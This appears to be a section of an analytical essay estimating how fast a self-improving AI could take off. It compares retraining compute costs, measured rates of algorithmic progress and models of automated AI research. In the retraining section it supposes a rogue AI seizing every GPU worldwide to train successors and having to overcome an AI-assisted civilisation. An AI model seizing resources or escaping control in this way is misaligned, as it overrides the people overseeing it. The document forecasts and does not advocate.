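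Habryka also said that the bottlenecks were algorithms and GPU production, and that energy limited neither. Cannell replied that energy efficiency is one of several kinds of efficiency that together determine intelligence per dollar, and that smaller circuits improve most of them at once. But he agreed that, nanotechnology aside, the main question was how much more ability better software could get from the same computation.

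### How long retraining takes

Cannell's best argument against a takeoff in days is that an AI that invents a better network design or learning method has to train a new network to benefit from it. This argument doesn't depend on the brain being near any physical limit. Cannell calculates how long the training would take if the AI controlled every high-end GPU in the world. In 2023 there were fewer than a million, each performing about 10^15 FLOP per second.

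He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much. The last column of the table gives a rough update, assuming that 30 gigawatts of data centres hold about 15 million GPUs of the same speed, at 2 kilowatts each.

| Size of training run | 1 million GPUs | 15 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 11 minutes |
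| 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 12 days | 19 hours |

If reaching human level takes 10^26 FLOP, the next level would have taken 12 days with all the GPUs of 2023. If reaching human level takes only 10^24 FLOP, the AI could have gained two levels in 31 hours, but the third would have taken another 12 days. Cannell's estimate of perhaps three levels in a week is slightly higher than his own figures support. With 15 million GPUs, all three levels would take less than a day.

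The limit on speed therefore weakens as the world builds more GPUs. Cannell replies that more hardware also makes an AI-assisted civilisation more capable, so a rogue AI would have more to overcome. The calculation also favours the AI by assuming that it could seize every GPU and train efficiently across all of them. Cannell expects each round to take 10 to 100 times as long without efficient distributed training.

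Some improvements might not need a full training run. One commenter expected most of them to come from fine-tuning (a short period of further training) and from combining existing components. Cannell thought large runs would remain important because they were the only way such models gained much long-term knowledge.

Another commenter expected the first few generations of self-improving AI to take a few months each, with each less than twice as good as the one before. They thought software alone might make the AI 10 to 1,000 times better before it needed new hardware. They were most concerned about a roughly 100-fold gain over six to twelve months, which would require later generations to arrive much faster than the first few.

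### Whether a small gain could be enough

Human evolution is hard to reconcile with the premise that a great leap in ability takes many orders of magnitude more computation. People can do far more than chimpanzees, such as build cities, but in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that people use only about ten times as much computation to learn as other primates. Cannell attributes about a threefold increase to a larger brain, another threefold to a longer childhood, and the rest to small changes in design.

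Cannell attributes most of the difference to language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. He thinks this could happen only once, so a tenfold gain for AI wouldn't have a comparable effect.

His critics doubted that it was the only such change. People probably had language long before farming and the industrial revolution, which both also sped up progress without a new kind of brain. Language also passes on only part of what a person knows, so much of a great scientist's skill dies with them. An AI that could copy its whole mind would pass on all of its skill.

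Another commenter asked about differences between people, noting that Einstein contributed far more to physics than an average scientist, though his brain was about the same size. Cannell accepted that some programmers are ten times as productive as others, but thought this was partly because they had started earlier and practised more. He also thought ability levelled off at the top, and did not believe John von Neumann was ten times as able as Einstein.

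### How much slack is left

Cannell uses video games to argue that software slack runs out quickly. Every few years a new generation of hardware arrived, and programmers soon learned to get nearly everything out of it. Even the best programming could not make a modern game engine run on an old Atari console. He also doubts that a radically better method exists, because brains and artificial networks resemble each other.

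A commenter replied that commercial developers mainly try to save programmers' time, not computation. The commenter thought that unlimited money for optimisation could at least halve the computing power a large modern game needs. Hobbyists have fitted elaborate animations into 64 kilobytes. But a twofold improvement is far from a takeoff, and small programs can still need a lot of computation.

AI offers better evidence than games because researchers can measure how much its software has improved. They choose a score and track how much computation developers need to train a model that reaches it. If that amount falls from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 3 × 10^24 in a year, software efficiency has tripled.

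*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction, covering 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Developers' growing use of computation still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

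Other kinds of evidence give similar rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a halving time of 9 months for image recognition (with a wide interval of 4 to 25 months), which is a 2.5-fold improvement a year. It also notes that training a model and running one have become more efficient at nearly the same rate.

Software efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of tens of thousands of times. Early AI software clearly had enormous room for improvement. But this gain is measured against the neural networks of 2012, so it doesn't show how much the brain's own methods could be improved.

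Cannell's estimate implies that 10^23 to 10^25 operations are enough to reach human ability, because the brain does it with that many. We cannot determine from measurements of synapses or watts whether a better method could do it with 10^20.

### Why estimates of software progress disagree

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses many tests instead of two and places all models on a single scale of capability. With the same training method, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) raises a model's capability by 0.168 units. Better methods raise it by 0.297 units a year when computation stays the same. A year of better methods is therefore worth this much extra computation:

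**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times**

The estimate rises to about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40, when it includes only the models with the best algorithms at each date. The highest estimate is a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded.

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, while MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, such as rewarding a model for solving problems. MIRI also draws its trend through the models that used their training computation most efficiently, which gives a steeper line than an average of all models would.

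MIRI also measures how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. Catching up can be much easier than being first. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers without counting the computation used to train the larger one. A 60-fold gain in catching up therefore doesn't mean the best models improve as if they had 60 times as much computation.

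Leaked test questions and training for the test can also distort these estimates by making newer models look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models have a further advantage because they use more computation to answer each question, and that computation doesn't count as training.

Uncertainty about the statistics is just as serious. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better data rather than better algorithms. An AI couldn't get that kind of improvement just by rewriting its own code, though it might be able to select or write better training data.

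The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. The next table shows how long a large gain would take at each of the main rates.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for 100-fold | Time for a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
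| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

A millionfold gain in a week would require software research to go roughly 180 to 700 times as fast as these trends. A 100-fold gain in a year would require hardly any acceleration at the highest rate, and research a little over four times as fast at the lowest. The measurements therefore make the extreme version of foom look far-fetched, but they give much less reason to dismiss the milder version.

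### If AI does the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that could do all the work of developing better AI, from choosing research questions to testing the results. If such systems doubled software efficiency, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would then speed up if the next doubling took less than twice as much research as the last.

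Past growth in staff gives a rough idea of how much research each doubling of efficiency takes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of about 140% a year, or 2.4-fold, since the release of ChatGPT. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, efficiency rises 2.7-fold a year, and each doubling takes about 1.84 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers would finish it in 92% of the time the previous doubling took.

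The acceleration would build slowly at that rate. A 100-fold gain would take just under four years instead of a little over four and a half. An initial jump in the amount of research could have a larger effect. If AI systems did ten times as much research as the people they replaced, all these times would be a tenth as long.

It is uncertain whether each doubling would take more or less time than the last. It would take 42% longer if the halving time is 14.3 months, the slow end of the 95% interval, and 31% less time if it is 4.5 months, the fast end. The calculation also combines staff growth since late 2022 with efficiency data that mostly come from earlier years.

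Rapid hiring also makes it hard to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. If the pace of software progress doubled while laboratories more than doubled their staff each year, the additional people could account for the speedup. Researchers would need to measure how much work the AI systems contributed and how quickly efficiency improved.

The calculation also leaves out the computation that experiments use. Staff numbers grew alongside the supply of chips, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computation for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If the number of AI researchers doubled while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much computation for experiments.

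This could be a serious limit, because some of the best ideas work well only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the innovations it tested made small models only about eight times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of network. The gain was far greater at the scale of 2023's largest models, and 72% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from.

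An AI that tested new ideas only on small models might therefore miss an advance like the transformer. Progress that depends on such rare discoveries could also come in jumps, so the average rate may not predict progress in any particular year well.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* distinguishes algorithms that depend on large amounts of computation from those that don't. It also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited hardware, found ways to match leading models with less computation. A shortage of chips makes large experiments harder, but it also gives researchers a reason to look for improvements that don't require such experiments.

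Hardware efficiency affects even a takeoff driven by software, because a laboratory with a fixed supply of power could run more experiments on more efficient chips.
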